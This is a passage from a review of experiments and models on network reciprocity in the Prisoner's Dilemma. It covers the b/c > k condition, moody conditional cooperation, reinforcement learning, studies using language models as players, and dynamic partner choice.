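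The stronger evidence that cooperation was stable when b/c was above k is that it fell more slowly over all 15 rounds (p = 0.001). The claim is also partly based on the lack of a significant trend in the last seven rounds, but that is weak evidence because the margin of error includes a decline as fast as the one in the other networks.

Defectors earned slightly more than cooperators even in the favourable networks. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the measured assortment, which was below the c/b that cooperators need to earn more than defectors (0.17 at a b/c of 6 and 0.25 at a b/c of 4). The clustering therefore removed most of the defectors' advantage but did not reverse it.

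The theory behind b/c > k requires more of clustering than that. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator outcompetes a defector for an empty place only if b(k − 1) × assortment is greater than ck. When b/c is 6, assortment must be above 0.22 with four neighbours and above 0.33 with two. When b/c is 4, it must be above 0.5 with two neighbours. Average assortment over the three combinations was 0.14. If people had only copied successful neighbours, clustering this weak would not have kept cooperation from declining.

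Something other than copying neighbours must have helped cooperation survive. In fixed networks where b/c was above k, defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 17.4% of the time, while cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection only 5.1% of the time. In the other fixed networks, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched 14.1% of the time. New cooperators therefore kept appearing in the networks with b/c above k, and clusters of cooperators there rarely broke up from within.

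### Does the rule explain the earlier failures?

Rand and colleagues compared the earlier experiments with the condition b/c > k. Some of the games cannot be reduced to a benefit and a cost, so for these they used a more general ratio,

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. With the payoffs of Grujić and colleagues it is 17/3, or 5.67.

The last column of the table gives a stricter test, based on the exact formula for regular graphs of limited size. In groups of 16 or 24, the required ratio is well above k.

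| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | Payoff ratio | Ratio required at that population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | 7.9 |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, larger neighbourhoods | 10 | 5 | above 10 |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, smaller neighbourhoods | 4 | 5 | above 4 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 |
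| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.1 on average | 5.67 | about 4.6 |

The figure for the uneven network comes from Konno's condition for players with unequal numbers of partners.

The explanation fits the results of Traulsen and colleagues, Cassar, and Suri and Watts well. Their payoffs were too low by either test, so the theory predicts no benefit from a fixed network. Neither Cassar nor Suri and Watts showed players what their neighbours earned, so players could not copy the most successful one.

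The experiment by Grujić and colleagues is less clear-cut. The general ratio comes from testing whether cooperators do better overall than defectors, whereas Ohtsuki and colleagues asked whether a lone cooperator has a better than average chance of taking over. For Nowak and May's payoffs with eight neighbours, the temptation must be below 1.42 to meet that second condition. The experiment used 10/7, or about 1.43, which missed the limit by less than one percent, yet cooperation fell to about 20%. The larger difficulty is that the predictions assume weak selection, and nobody knows how far they apply to people playing for money.

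Two experiments met the condition, and cooperation declined anyway. Kirchkamp and Nagel used a ratio of 5 with four neighbours, but they did not tell players how the payoffs worked, so players had to infer this from the choices and earnings they saw. Rand and colleagues think this made people experiment, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no measure of experimentation. It also does not explain why Kirchkamp and Nagel found less cooperation on circles than in fully connected groups, since failing the condition should only remove the advantage of a sparse network.

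The experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues is harder to discount, because its players knew the payoffs and saw what their neighbours earned. Rand and colleagues object that it had only one run on each network, and so only two independent observations, and that its teenage players may have experimented more than adults would. The small number of runs does weaken the statistical evidence, since players on the same network influence one another. But each network had more than 600 players, and cooperation fell by half on both.

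The second objection also fits poorly with the data from Rand and colleagues. They found that people made fewer spontaneous switches to defection when the payoffs favoured cooperation, which suggests that the pupils had a reason to experiment less. But very little experimentation would have been enough to remove the advantage. On a large square grid where a tenth of all choices are random, the critical ratio is about 5.6, just below the 5.67 in the experiment. A random choice changes a player's strategy only half the time, so this corresponds to a spontaneous switching rate of 5%, about the rate that Rand and colleagues measured among cooperators in their most favourable networks. The theory predicts that cooperation would fail on the grid with slightly more experimentation.

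The same reasoning weakens one of the successes. Rand and colleagues calculated that with a switching rate of 5.1%, the critical ratio is 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, so all three favourable combinations still exceed it. These figures assume a large population. Even without experimentation, a ring of 24 players with four neighbours each needs a ratio of 5.5, and a ring of 15, the size of the smallest session, needs 7.4. Together, experimentation and small groups may push the critical ratio above the 6 that the players had.

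### Does the threshold itself matter?

Only three of the nine combinations meet the condition, and none of them has six neighbours. On average, these three have a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than the other six (5.3 against 3.3) and fewer neighbours (2.7 against 4.7). They would therefore average more cooperation even if cooperation simply rose with the benefit and fell with the number of neighbours, with no threshold at b/c = k.

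Rand and colleagues checked part of this by adding b/c to their regressions. Final cooperation was still higher above the threshold, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). They did not report the same check for the number of neighbours. Several other comparisons, including the main one in the laboratory and the one between shuffled and fixed neighbours in the last online round, have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. The evidence for clustering is much stronger (p < 0.001) and remains so after controlling for the number of neighbours.

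The experiment gives little support to the idea that fewer partners are better once the condition is met. Among the three favourable combinations, the one with four neighbours ended with the most cooperation, although it has the highest threshold. Each combination had four sessions, so that order may be due to chance.

Cooperating also cost more for players with more neighbours. Helping two neighbours cost 20 points, and helping six cost 60. Some players may defect because they hesitate to spend 60 points in a round, whatever the structure of the network.

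### Breaking even

Rand and colleagues suggest another interpretation of the condition b/c > k. A cooperator pays ck in total, so when the condition holds, the benefit b from a single cooperating neighbour exceeds this cost. If people kept cooperating as long as they did not lose by it, the threshold would be in the same place even if nobody copied anyone else.

Such players would also produce clusters. Suppose 65% of the people on a ring with two neighbours each cooperate at first, in random positions. About 12% of these cooperators have no cooperating neighbour and lose money. If they stop cooperating and everyone else continues as before, cooperation settles at 57%, and every remaining cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour who also stays. In the shuffled version, some cooperators meet only defectors in each round, so more of them stop and cooperation keeps falling. Both outcomes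 resemble the results of Rand and colleagues.

The simple version of this rule fails in the games of Grujić and colleagues and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. In these games, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns zero, the same as a defector surrounded by defectors. Cooperating can never leave a player below zero, so players who only wanted to break even would have had no reason to stop. Cooperation still fell to between 20% and 30%. People may compare their earnings with those of their neighbours, or with what they could have earned by defecting, as well as with zero.

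Simple learning is another possible explanation. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulates players who learn from their own payoffs instead of imitating neighbours. With two neighbours each, the simulated players cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when the ratio was 6, but not when it was 2. Experiments with people showed the same pattern.

Ordinary reciprocity could contribute too, since people on a fixed network meet the same neighbours every round. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in earlier experiments even though neighbours were fixed. Repetition alone is therefore not enough, but reciprocity also works better when help is worth more and partners are few. A player who makes a single choice for all neighbours cannot punish one defector without hurting the other neighbours. The punishment harms at most one bystander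 when the player has two neighbours, but up to five when the player has six.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping b/c above k while changing how many cooperating neighbours a cooperator needs to break even, for example by paying everyone a fixed sum or charging everyone a fixed fee each round. This would not change the differences in earnings that lead people to copy more successful neighbours.

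### Later experiments

Later researchers have mostly changed the design instead of repeating it. Hauser et al. (2016) used a ring with two fixed neighbours, where helping cost 6 units and gave the neighbour 18, so the benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 met the condition. But players also played a public goods game with the whole group, and they made a separate choice for each neighbour. They could refuse to help one neighbour without hurting the other, which makes reciprocity much easier than on the ring of Rand and colleagues.

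*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which people on a square grid with vacant sites could move as well as choose a strategy, with payoffs equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. Clusters of cooperators formed briefly and then dissolved, which shows how fragile such clusters can be among real people. The experiment does not test a fixed network, because players could leave their neighbours.

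Networks might also promote cooperation by spreading news about who cooperates. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (2016) tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and found no such benefit.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) also repeated the design of Rand and colleagues, with language models as the players, and as its title indicates, the fixed network did not keep them cooperating.

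## Do people decide the way the models assume?

The theory behind b/c > k assumes that players copy successful neighbours. The experiments with people allow a direct test of this, because the researchers recorded every choice and what the player could see when making it.

### Copying the best neighbour

Traulsen and colleagues had people play on fixed grids, where they could see what each neighbour had earned. The team compared 5,760 of the players' decisions with Nowak and May's rule, under which everyone copies the strategy of the highest earner nearby. At the start, 62% of the choices fitted the rule, and the share that did not fit shrank by about 4% per round.

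A match of 62% is weak evidence of copying, because a player who tossed a coin would match the rule half the time. People would produce the same figure if they chose at random in 76% of cases and copied the best neighbour in the rest. By round 25, the estimated share of random choices falls to 30%. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who behaved this way, cooperation declined much as it had in the real groups, and whether neighbours were fixed or shuffled made almost no difference. Random choices at this rate break up clusters of cooperators but also produce most of the cooperation that remains.

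The clearest evidence comes from players whose four neighbours all did the same as they did, leaving nobody different to copy. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Players who chose at random half the time would switch a quarter of the time. On a large square grid, choosing at random only 20% of the time raises the critical ratio from 4 to about 6.9.

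These choices may not be random from the player's point of view. Traulsen and colleagues point out that someone surrounded by cooperators may defect to get the highest possible payoff before a neighbour does. Defecting for this reason has the same effect on clusters as defecting at random.

The 2012 reanalysis by Grujić and colleagues also covered the groups with shuffled neighbours. There, about 75% of choices appeared to copy the best-earning neighbour, and the share grew during the game. However, that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. To see how much of the match was coincidence, the researchers kept each player's sequence of choices but assigned random neighbours, repeating this 10,000 times. Players matched their best-earning neighbour only slightly more often in the real data than in these randomised versions, although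 the difference was statistically significant.

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, applied the same kind of test to three fixed-grid experiments: the one by Traulsen and colleagues, the 169-player grid and the 625-pupil grid. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched the best neighbour's, but scrambling the players' positions gave similar results. They found no significant evidence of this kind of copying, though they acknowledge the test cannot rule it out completely.

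### Moody conditional cooperation

A different rule fits all three experiments. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are unlikely to cooperate, and having more cooperating neighbours either makes no difference or makes them slightly less likely to. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, because the response depends on the player's last choice, or mood. In Traulsen and colleagues' data, the number of cooperating neighbours seems to have no effect unless the two moods are analysed separately.

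In the same data, the size of a neighbour's earnings lead made no difference to whether a player adopted the neighbour's strategy when Grujić and colleagues compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Without that restriction, players were more likely to adopt a neighbour's strategy the larger the lead, as under pairwise comparison, but the lead depends partly on how many cooperators are nearby. Simulated players who followed the moody rule and ignored everyone's earnings produced the same apparent response to payoffs. Simulated players who did respond to payoffs did not produce the moody pattern.

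This "payoff irrelevance" concerns the neighbours' earnings, and the payoffs of the game itself may still matter. Players surrounded by defectors were much less likely to keep cooperating in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, where cooperating with a defector cost money, than in the other two, where it cost nothing. The payoffs may not be the whole explanation, though, because only Traulsen and colleagues described the choices to players as cooperative or non-cooperative.

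If people follow the moody rule, a fixed network does little to help them cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated a population with the mix of behaviour seen in the experiments: some people who nearly always defect, a few who nearly always cooperate, and a majority of moody conditional cooperators. Cooperation was at the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Grujić and colleagues also found no benefit from fixed neighbours when they simulated the moody rule on grids much larger than the original 4-by-4 grids. They caution that other payoffs could change this result, and the theory predicts no benefit at payoffs as low as the ones they used.

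### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

Comparing players' choices with rules after the fact cannot settle whether earnings influence those choices. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, therefore varied what players could see. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4-by-4 grids with fixed neighbours. In five sessions, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and in four they saw only the choices.

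Players who saw the earnings responded more strongly to them. In the team's regression, a player whose best neighbour with the opposite strategy earned 10 points more switched about 44% of the time if earnings were visible and 35% if they were not. (A player could earn at most 24 points in a round.) This suggests that people copy success to some extent. The very small p-values overstate the statistical evidence, because the regression treats each person's 50 decisions as independent. Grujić and Lenaerts also suggest that players may simply have reacted emotionally to being outearned.

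Copying successful neighbours did not help cooperation in this experiment. Defectors earned much more than cooperators, so players who copied high earners mostly learned to defect. In the regression, visible earnings were associated with slightly less cooperation. In both versions, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds.

The low cooperation does not contradict the theory. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5 and everyone had four neighbours, so the condition b/c > k held, and Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that the condition may need revision. But it applies to large populations. In a group of 16 with four neighbours each, the exact critical ratio is 7.

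### Reciprocity with few partners

Having fewer partners might help cooperators even if people don't copy their neighbours. A person with two partners can remember how each behaved and respond accordingly, which is much harder with 20. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, built a model on this idea after arguing that copying a successful neighbour can be irrational.

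A square grid with b = 5 and c = 1 illustrates their objection. In a 2-by-2 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator earns 6 and each defector beside the block earns 5. If one of these defectors copies a cooperator, its earnings drop from 5 to 1, because it now helps all four of its neighbours but gets help from only one. The cooperator it copied earned more because its position in the block gave it two cooperating neighbours.

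In the model by Dercole and colleagues, players are either defectors or reciprocators. Reciprocators cooperate, but if a neighbour exploits them, they stop playing with that neighbour for several rounds before trying again. From time to time, each player estimates which strategy will earn more against its current neighbours and adopts it, rather than copying another player.

Let P be the share of rounds in which a reciprocator plays with a neighbour who always defects. A player with k neighbours, m of them reciprocators, can expect to earn per round in the long run

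as a reciprocator: m(b − c) − (k − m)cP,

as a defector: mbP.

Reciprocating therefore pays better if

b/c > 1 + (k/m) × P/(1 − P).

Reciprocators time their breaks according to how often players reconsider their strategy. If players reconsider once every 20 rounds on average, P is about 0.20. A player with one reciprocating neighbour then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.0 if it has four partners, 3.6 if it has ten and 26.5 if it has 99. The required ratio rises roughly linearly with the number of partners, much as in the rule b/c > k, but for a different reason.

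In this model, having few partners matters mainly when cooperators are rare. Once half of a player's neighbours reciprocate, the required ratio is 1.5, however many neighbours the player has. Players also have to look ahead, since those who consider only the next round always defect. Dercole and colleagues showed that cooperation can start from any two linked cooperators and take over, provided players are far-sighted enough and the ratio is high enough.

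### One choice for everyone

The reciprocators in this model can stop playing with one neighbour and continue with the others. In most network experiments, people can respond only to all their neighbours at once, which weakens each neighbour's incentive to cooperate.

Suppose everyone cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A player who defects once saves ck. Each of the player's k neighbours then becomes less likely to cooperate by 1/k, which lowers the player's expected payoff by b/k per neighbour, or b in total. Ignoring later rounds, defecting is unprofitable if b > ck, which is again the condition b/c > k, even though players here don't copy each other.

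Real people respond much less strongly. In the experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts, each additional cooperating neighbour raised the chance that a player would cooperate by about 2.7 percentage points, averaged over both moods, compared with 25 under the full reciprocity just described. Defecting for one round saved a player 4 points and led to an expected loss of only about half a point in the next round. The reciprocity in these groups was therefore far too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

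Reciprocity works much better between two people than in larger groups. In a 2012 experiment that Grujić ran with other colleagues, groups of two to five people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80%. Grujić and colleagues reported no such rise in larger groups, where players behaved much the same whether the group had three, four or five members. Behavior differed between players with one partner and those with two, who could no longer direct a response at a single person. Reciprocity therefore does not seem to weaken steadily with each extra partner.

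More partners may also weaken reciprocity when people can respond to each one separately. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (2024), participants met the members of their group one at a time. They repeated the partner's last choice 70% of the time, but slightly less often in larger groups. They also cooperated less with a partner they had not met for a while, which suggests that memory plays a part. Yet overall cooperation rose with group size. Group members could be excluded, which may have kept cooperation high.

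Grujić and colleagues found the same moody pattern in shuffled groups as on fixed grids, although players in the shuffled groups did not know what their new neighbours had done before. When people who had met cooperators went on to cooperate with different people, they were not rewarding anyone in particular. Much of the conditional cooperation on fixed grids may therefore not be reciprocity between partners either.

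### Learning from one's own payoffs

A simple form of learning can produce the moody pattern in both fixed and shuffled groups. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Takahiro Ezaki and Naoki Masuda simulated players who ignore what others choose or earn. Each player has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff it regards as satisfactory. A player becomes more likely to repeat its last choice if that choice earned more than the aspiration level, and less likely if it earned less. The larger the gap, the larger the change. Players also do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time.

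In the main simulations, 100 players on a ring had two neighbours each, began with an 80% probability of cooperating and aspired to an average of 1 per neighbour. The cost c was 1. The table gives the payoff per neighbour and its effect on the player's last choice:

| Last choice | Cooperating neighbours | b/c = 6 | b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 5, more likely to repeat | 1, no change |
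| Cooperate | 1 | 2, more likely to repeat | 0, less likely to repeat |
| Cooperate | 0 | −1, less likely to repeat | −1, less likely to repeat |
| Defect | 2 | 6, more likely to repeat | 2, more likely to repeat |
| Defect | 1 | 3, more likely to repeat | 1, no change |
| Defect | 0 | 0, less likely to repeat | 0, less likely to repeat |

When b/c is 2, no outcome encourages a cooperator to continue. When it is 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to encourage a cooperator to continue, so two neighbouring cooperators can keep each other cooperating. They must remain neighbours for this to work, which explains why a fixed ring helped these players at the higher ratio but not at the lower one.

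The advantage of the fixed ring shrank as the number of neighbours increased. The figures in the table may explain why. At a ratio of 6, a cooperator is satisfied only if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate. With six neighbours this means at least three, so two adjacent cooperators can no longer keep each other satisfied. Where the fixed ring did better, cooperators were also clustered, even though nobody copied a neighbour, so the clustering that Rand and colleagues measured among their players is not evidence of imitation.

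The model also explains the moody pattern. Players with more cooperating neighbours earn more, which makes cooperators more inclined to cooperate and defectors more inclined to defect. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) applied this idea to the earlier experiments and found that the shape of the network made no difference to the results. The later simulations suggest that it matters, but only when the ratio is high and neighbours are few.

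Ezaki and Masuda chose the aspiration level and the error rate instead of measuring them in people. The fixed ring kept its advantage over a fairly wide range of both, but the match with the experiments shows only that this kind of learning could have produced their results.

### Language models as players

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which would make it possible to test many more networks. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works by repeating the experiment on 1,229 Spanish pupils with models in the pupils' place. The networks and payoffs stayed the same, and each model was told what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. The two choices were labelled green and brown so that a model would be less likely to recognize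 the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The nine open-weight models they tried on the grid cooperated at very different rates. One of them, Llama 4, came closest to the pupils, with an early decline in cooperation followed by a stable level, and the researchers used it for the remaining runs. The table compares average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| | Pupils | Llama 4 |
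|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Grid, shuffled neighbours | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Uneven network, shuffled neighbours | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

The averages are fairly close, but on the fixed grid this is partly because the model was chosen as the best of nine on that grid. The model's players were also too alike in three of the four conditions. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours and on the shuffled grid, a much simpler simulation, in which everyone cooperated at random with the same average probability, came closer to the spread among pupils.

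The model's players differed even more from the pupils in how they responded to their neighbours. On the fixed grid, players who had just cooperated had a chance of cooperating again that typically differed by about 40 percentage points from that of pupils with the same share of cooperating neighbours. After defecting, the players and the pupils responded to cooperating neighbours in opposite ways. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random reduced the 40-point gap to about 25 points.

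Different decisions can therefore produce a similar overall curve, which matters for predicting what people would do on a new network or with new payoffs. Language models playing under Rand and colleagues' design, for example, did not keep cooperating as people had.

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 players on several networks with almost the same number of links. A small language model ran the players, who were given different personality types. Unlike in most experiments with people, the players made a separate choice for each neighbour. They cooperated most on a regular network where each had four neighbours, and less when some links led to distant players. On a scale-free network, changing the personalities of the hubs raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

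The personality descriptions largely determined these results. In games between pairs, players described as "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. Qiu's simulations describe how populations of such language models behave and can suggest arrangements worth testing, but they do not show how people would behave on the same networks, because Qiu did not compare the players with human ones.

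## Is it better to let players cut links than to impose a sparse network?

On a fixed network, a cooperator cannot leave a defecting neighbour, but in real life people can drop a partner. If cooperators cut their links to defectors and keep their links to one another, they interact mostly with cooperators however many partners they have, so the network need not become sparse.

### How relinking changes the game

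Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 players with an average of 10 to 40 partners each. Half the players started as cooperators. At each step, a player either compared itself with a random neighbour and perhaps copied it, or reconsidered a link.

Every player in this model prefers a cooperating partner, because cooperators give their partners higher payoffs. A cooperator linked to a defector therefore tries to move the link to one of the defector's other neighbours. Its chance of succeeding depends only slightly on how much it earns compared with the defector. A cooperator that earns 30 points less still succeeds 46% of the time. If two defectors share a link, one of them may move it away from the other. Nobody tries to leave a cooperator, so only defectors lose links, and the total number of links stays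 the same.

Suppose b = 2, c = 1 and everyone has 30 partners, half of them cooperators. A cooperator earns nothing and a defector earns 30. Once the cooperator has replaced all its defecting partners with cooperators, it earns 30, while a defector left with ten cooperating partners earns 20. Players who compare earnings then tend to copy the cooperator.

The outcome depends on W, the number of link updates per strategy update. At W = 0 the network is fixed, and with 30 partners each the population behaves as if well mixed. Above a W of about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors even at b/c = 2, whereas on a large fixed network with death-birth updating, b/c would have to exceed 30. The critical W rose with the average number of partners, since players then have more links to correct. Having many partners is still a handicap in this model, but players can overcome it by relinking faster,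 without a larger benefit.

*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) presents a follow-up model in which the speed of relinking also evolves. This led to an arms race between cooperators and defectors to adjust their links more quickly.

A rule that Jorge Pacheco and colleagues introduced in 2006 makes it possible to calculate how relinking changes the game. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, applied it to 100 players. When the rule selects two players without a link, they form one with a probability of 0.0225, whatever their strategies. When it selects two players with a link, they break it with a probability of 0.1 if both cooperate, 0.32 if both defect and 0.8 if only one cooperates. If links change much faster than strategies, the share of time that two players have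 a link settles at

formation probability / (formation probability + breaking probability).

Multiplying this share by the payoff of a game gives what each player earns from a potential partner on average:

| Player and partner | Share of time with a link | Payoff per game | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 18.4% | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| Cooperator with defector | 2.7% | −0.5 | −0.014 |
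| Defector with cooperator | 2.7% | 1 | 0.027 |
| Defector with defector | 6.6% | 0 | 0 |

A defector still earns the most from a single game with a cooperator, but such games are now so rare that a cooperator earns more over time from another cooperator than a defector does. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. By these figures, cooperators earn more than defectors once they make up more than about 18% of the population. In the simulations, too, cooperation spread only if links changed fast enough and enough players cooperated at the start.

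Yoshino and Masuda began some simulations with a complete graph and others with a random network in which players had eight partners on average. The results were almost the same, as expected when fast relinking replaces the original links. At the rates above, a population of cooperators settles at about 18 partners each and a population of defectors at about seven, out of a possible 99, so the complete graph loses more than four fifths of its links. In the model of Santos and colleagues, cooperators won without any reduction in the number of links, so the mechanism does not require a sparser network.

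Cooperation also survived when players averaged their payoffs instead of adding them up, and when links between cooperators broke more easily than links between defectors. The second case required more favourable conditions, and by the same calculation the required starting share of cooperators is about 71%. Cooperation survived under death-birth updating but rarely under birth-death updating, under which cooperators also fail on fixed networks.

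### Why a medium number of partners may be best

In *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010) started with a single cooperator on a scale-free network of defectors, under weak selection and death-birth updating. Players exchanged partners without changing anyone's number of links. Under the simplest rule, a player took a random new partner, who dropped one of its own partners at random. Under a second rule, the new partner dropped a defector if it had one. Under a third, the player looked for the new partner among the neighbours of a cooperating neighbour.

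Relinking at random reduced a cooperator's chance of taking over, because it broke up groups of cooperators. When cooperators were much more likely to replace defecting partners than cooperating ones, that chance rose well above its value on a fixed network. It was highest when players had about 14 to 18 partners on average.

Kun and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A cooperator with few partners suffers badly when a defector replaces one of them, while a cooperator with many partners loses little, and under the third rule its cooperating partners can lead it to a new partner. But when players have too many partners, cooperators have trouble forming groups.

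Kun and colleagues set b equal to the average number of partners, or to twice that number, so help was worth four times as much with 16 partners as with four. The peak therefore does not show that 16 partners are better than four at the same benefit. On fixed networks, cooperators' chance of taking over falls as partners are added even when b is scaled this way, so relinking changes the effect of extra partners. It is unclear how much relinking would help at a constant benefit.

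They also point out that animals in cooperative species often have similar numbers of associates. Their figures support this only loosely. Ring-tailed coatis, sticklebacks and guppies average roughly 10 to 28 associates, but the other seven species they list, including killer whales, dolphins and zebras, all have fewer than 14.

When Kun and colleagues also let defectors avoid other defectors, relinking under the simplest rule no longer helped cooperators, but it still helped under the other two rules.

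### Letting people choose their partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often. People tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. The number of partners varied more from player to player than in fixed networks, and links between two cooperators lasted longer. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), selfish players often became isolated, and those who had lost their place in a group were twice as eager to cooperate. However, the overall gain was small, and the team found no significant benefit at the slower of the two rates of change.

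Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave players more control in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, starting with five partners each. Players could see everyone's recent choices, propose a link to anyone and cut any of their own links without the partner's consent. A new link needed both players' consent. Two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector played a cooperator, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator lost 1.

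When players could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game and collapsed only near the end. On fixed networks it declined throughout. A single change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes added progressively less.

Players who could change their links mainly added partners. Only 10% of the changes were deletions, and when players could make three or five changes a round, the network was close to complete by the fourth round. Cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors and rarely cut those links afterwards, because a new link to a cooperator earned 4 points a round, while cutting a link to a defector saved only 1. When defection appeared late in the game, cooperators began to defect instead of cutting their links to defectors.

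Wang and colleagues then made it worse to be linked to a defector. A cooperator now lost 5 points to a defector, and two defectors lost 1 point each. Deletions rose to 22% of link changes, most of them near the end of the game. The network became even denser in the early rounds, yet cooperation was higher and lasted longer. In seven of the nine games in which players could change links, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds.

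On a fixed network, adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change who earns more among players with equal numbers of partners. When players can cut links, it matters whether a link earns or loses points, because the alternative is no link. They may therefore tolerate defectors as long as the losses are small.

One weakness of the experiment is that only 108 people played in its 94 games, averaging about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues adjusted for experience statistically, but practised players may use links differently from newcomers.

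### Can links change too fast?

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied the speed of link changes by placing 1,529 people in 90 networks averaging 17 players. Each person played only once. Helping a partner cost 50 points and gave the partner 100. Each pair had a 20% chance of starting with a link, so players began with about three partners on average. In each of 15 rounds, the software picked a fixed percentage of all pairs and let one randomly chosen member of each pair form or cut their link without the other's consent. The researchers tested nine values of this percentage, called the rewiring rate, from 0 to 100%.

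Cooperation started at about 65% at every rewiring rate. It fell at rates of 0, 30% and 100%, and held up best at 70%. At every rate above zero, network density rose from 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.7, or 10 to 11 partners per player, by the first round at the fastest rates and by the ninth at a rate of 10%. Density therefore cannot explain why cooperation held up at some of these rates and declined at others; the networks differed in who was linked to whom.

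At low rates, people who had few partners accepted almost anyone, including defectors, and became choosier only after they had collected enough links. By then many cooperators were surrounded by defectors. A cooperator was more likely than not to defect when fewer than 42% of its neighbours cooperated, whereas a defector was more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86% did. At rates of 70% to 90%, cooperators cut links to defectors faster than defectors could attach themselves again. Shirado and colleagues argue that at 100% defectors reattached themselves faster than cooperators could cut them off, and that cooperators who could not get rid of them began to defect.

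This explanation is incomplete. If cooperators always cut links to defectors and defectors always restored them, about half of all cooperator–defector pairs would be linked in the long run whatever the rate, because either player is equally likely to have decided last. The decline at 100% must also involve the way people's choices changed during the game. With only ten sessions per rate, the position of the peak is uncertain too, and Shirado and colleagues emphasize the rise and fall more than the 70% figure.

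The decline may also depend on players being able to form links without the other player's consent. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where cooperators could refuse a defector's proposal, more frequent changes never reduced cooperation.

In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that people were less sensitive to their neighbours' behaviour when links could change, though selfishness remained contagious. They suggest that cooperating can make sense even among defectors if it attracts new partners.

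### Comparing choice with an imposed sparse network

These experiments show that people cooperate more when they can choose partners than on a fixed network with the same payoffs. But theory predicts no benefit from the fixed networks they used, because neither experiment meets the condition b/c > k, where b/c is the benefit-to-cost ratio and k is the average number of partners. Shirado and colleagues used a ratio of 2 and an average of about three partners. Wang and colleagues gave everyone five partners, and the general form of the ratio for their first payoffs is 2.2.

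The 2014 ring experiment, which did meet that condition, allows a rougher comparison. Cooperation there fell from 65% to 53% over 15 rounds with two or four fixed neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 or 6. With a rewiring rate of 70%, cooperation stayed near 65% over the same number of rounds, although the ratio was only 2 and players ended up with about ten partners. Letting players choose partners thus seems to sustain cooperation at ratios too low for a fixed sparse network to do so.

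Letting players cut links also avoids the trade-off between protecting cooperators and keeping total gains high. In Wang and colleagues' first game, a cooperator earns 20 points a round with five cooperating partners and 92 points with 23 such partners.

### When people cannot see or refuse a defector

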